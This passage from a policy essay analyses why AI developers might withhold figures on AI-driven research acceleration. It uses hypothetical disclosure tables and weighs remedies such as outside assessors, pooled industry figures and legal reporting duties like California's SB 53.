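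| Chance that the developer has the figure | Price of silence, investors only | Price of silence, investors and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47.2 | 49.0 |
| 0.8 | 30.9 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 43.2 |

In the bottom row, everyone knows that the developer has the figure, yet unravelling still stops. Of 1,000 such developers, 432 hide values below 43.2, which average 21.6, and 200 hide values above 80, which average 90. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay 43.2 for each developer. If a developer removes all doubt about its ability to measure and later stays silent, the price investors pay for it is 47 points lower when they are the only audience, but only about 6 points lower with both audiences.

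This result depends on severe restrictions and cautious regulators. If the restrictions cost only 30, every developer above 80 would publish, and the price of silence in the bottom row would return to 0. Regulators might also act on suspicion. In the bottom row, about 32 percent of silent developers have values above 80, compared with 20 percent of all developers. A regulator that intervened when that share reached 30 percent would restrict every silent developer, so silence would no longer protect those with high values.

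Unverifiable figures can also be more believable when a company has two audiences. In Frank Gigler's 1994 model, a company wants investors to think demand is strong and competitors to think it is weak. Exaggerating to investors attracts competitors, so investors can partly believe the company's claims without proof. In a 1993 model by Paul Newman and Richard Sansing, a company facing a similar conflict may disclose only a broad range. Anthropic's public statement in August that the speedup was below 2 resembles such a range, although nothing shows that the company chose the wording for this reason.

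### A hypothetical missing figure

A hypothetical example shows how having two audiences affects a disclosure series. Suppose a developer reports that its models are improving 1.6 times as fast as they used to, and six months later reports 1.8 times. Its safety policy sets a threshold of 2. When the third figure is due, the developer publishes nothing.

Before that date, outsiders thought the third figure would probably be slightly higher than the second. If it was, they saw a 10 percent chance that the developer would stay silent, perhaps because of a delay. They put the chance of silence at 50 percent if the figure was lower, which would disappoint investors, or past the threshold, which would alarm regulators.

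| Third figure | Belief beforehand | Chance of silence | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (say 1.5) | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slightly higher (say 1.9) | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Past the threshold (say 2.4) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The total chance of silence is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30, and dividing each part by 0.30 gives the last column. After silence, outsiders think both extremes are more likely. Their average expectation hardly changes, falling from 1.88 to 1.87, but the standard deviation rises from about 0.31 to 0.40.

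An investor who cares only about the average would therefore barely react, but a regulator who cares about the threshold would see the chance that the developer has passed it rise from 20 to 33 percent. An event study of the share price might show no penalty even though the silence had done political damage.

If the developer had never published a figure, and outsiders expected it to stay silent whatever the figure was, its silence would not have changed their beliefs. For a developer past the threshold, the disadvantage of having started is this increase from 20 to 33 percent. Silence still conceals a lot, since publishing the figure would have raised the chance to 100 percent. Publishing the first two figures may also have brought benefits, such as credibility or new recruits, which the argument for never starting leaves out.

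### Other reasons for silence

Trade secrets are the best-documented reason for withholding information about AI research. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers there said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or reflect badly on its Gemini models. But secrecy explains why developers withhold details better than it explains why they withhold a headline figure. METR could still report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, and that number tells a rival little about how to speed up its own progress.

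Security is also a reason for developers to withhold their methods and bottlenecks, because a detailed account of what slows a developer down could help a hostile government decide what to steal. It is a weak reason to withhold a rough estimate of the developer's speed.

A developer might also stay silent because it has no figure it trusts. Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure tracks AI's role in research well, and recommend using several together. A cautious developer could reasonably wait for an agreed definition. Chan and colleagues also expect some developers to hesitate because disclosure would reveal that they are behind, while leading companies may advertise how much more efficiently they use computing power. A company could hide such bad news without any fear of setting a precedent.

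Some measures are close to their maximum. In September, Claude's share of Anthropic's code was less than 10 percentage points below 100%. As the share rose, human review of the code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so the share is now a poor guide to what limits the company's speed. The index of work that Claude leads might also near its maximum. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. But while a ceiling gives a developer a reason to stop publishing a measure, it doesn't explain why a developer would never start.

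Many companies also disclose little about anything. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes an annual index that scores AI companies out of 100 on how open they are about their main models. The average was 40, with one group around 75, another around 35 and a third around 15. If a company in the lowest group publishes no research-acceleration figure, its general secrecy is enough to explain why. Publishing also takes effort. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that the time required, along with results too small to be worth writing up, probably accounts for most unpublished safety work.

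Fear of precedent differs from all of these explanations because it concerns repetition. It should make a developer more willing to publish a fact once than to publish it regularly. The table lists observations that would help distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would point to fear of precedent instead |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The developer publishes old or rounded figures regularly | It publishes a detailed study once but refuses to give even a rounded figure every quarter |
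| Security | It withholds the same details from single studies and regular reports | It releases those details in a study that it says it will not repeat |
| No agreed measure | It begins once several developers adopt the same definition | It stays silent after they do |
| A measure near its ceiling | It replaces the measure with one that has room to rise | It drops a measure that still has room to rise and replaces it with nothing |
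| General secrecy or lack of effort | It also withholds facts that it would need to publish only once | It publishes such facts freely and withholds only recurring measures |

Some of what developers did in 2026 is consistent with fear of precedent. For example, OpenAI did not set a date for its next figures, and Anthropic changed the form of its staff estimates. But companies still working out what to measure would behave the same way. Internal documents would settle the question more directly, for instance if a lawsuit revealed managers discussing a figure they had and the expectations that publishing it would create.

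Google DeepMind's report of no significant speedup is hard to reconcile with several of the explanations. If developers mainly hid weak results, they should have hidden one like this. But a low figure can reassure regulators.

### Making it cheaper to start

A developer that fears setting a precedent could announce an end date with its first figure. If it promises only three half-yearly figures, it will be silent after the third whatever the next value would have been. In the hypothetical, the probability of silence becomes 1 in every case, so outsiders' beliefs stay at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. No developer appears to have tried this. The public would lose the figures just when AI might be doing most of the research. The promise would also be hard to keep, because a developer with a flattering fourth figure would be tempted to publish it. Once outsiders expected that, they would find silence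 suspicious again.

An outside assessor, rather than the developer, could decide whether and when to publish results. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI at regular intervals. Anthropic has said that its planned outside evaluators will have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. If the evaluators choose the dates and publish the results, outsiders cannot infer from a gap in the series whether the developer liked the latest figure.

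In practice, the developer has kept much of the control. METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Brinsa notes that the company could decline individual requests. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions, and having an assessor makes each silence easier to interpret. But a developer that ended the arrangement would face the same question as one that stopped publishing its own figure.

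Developers could also start disclosing together. METR planned to combine its company assessments into public reports on the whole industry, and Chan and colleagues suggest using industry-wide totals to make figures less sensitive. If three developers had speedups of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1 and published only the average of 1.6, outsiders couldn't tell which was lagging, so none would have set an individual precedent.

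The average also hides that one developer has passed 2, which is what regulators most want to know. Yet it hides little from the participants, since the developer at 2.1 can work out that the other two average 1.35. If one of the three later withdraws, the others may have to explain why the figure now covers only two companies. Starting together also gives developers no shared excuse for leaving later, whereas companies that stopped in 2020 could cite the pandemic.

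A legal duty to disclose would remove the reason to fear starting a series, because developers could no longer choose to stop. Developers that would avoid a voluntary series might welcome a duty that also bound their rivals. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closest to creating a regular series. It requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to the state, by default every three months. The summaries go to officials, not the public, and don't have to include a research-acceleration figure.

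State incident-reporting laws require even less. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, examined a breach in 2026 that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It concluded that the laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, and that when they do apply, they require "only the scantest of information".

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, partly because publishing some measures would reveal a company's strategy. A developer that reports privately also sets no precedent with the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that recent laws and voluntary commitments already favour private disclosure, and that this cannot create the trust that public disclosure does. Confidential reports could also leave the public worse informed if developers treated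 them as a substitute for publishing.

A public duty would need a definition that developers couldn't interpret to suit themselves, and Lorica points out that regulators haven't settled what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. The duty would also have to include measurement, or a developer could comply by collecting no data. A narrower law might avoid some of these problems by requiring an announcement only when a developer passes a fixed threshold. If every developer obeyed it, silence in the hypothetical would rule out the most dangerous case, leaving a 75 percent chance that the figure was lower and a 25 percent chance that it was slightly higher. Regulators could then worry less when a developer said nothing, but investors would have more reason to worry.
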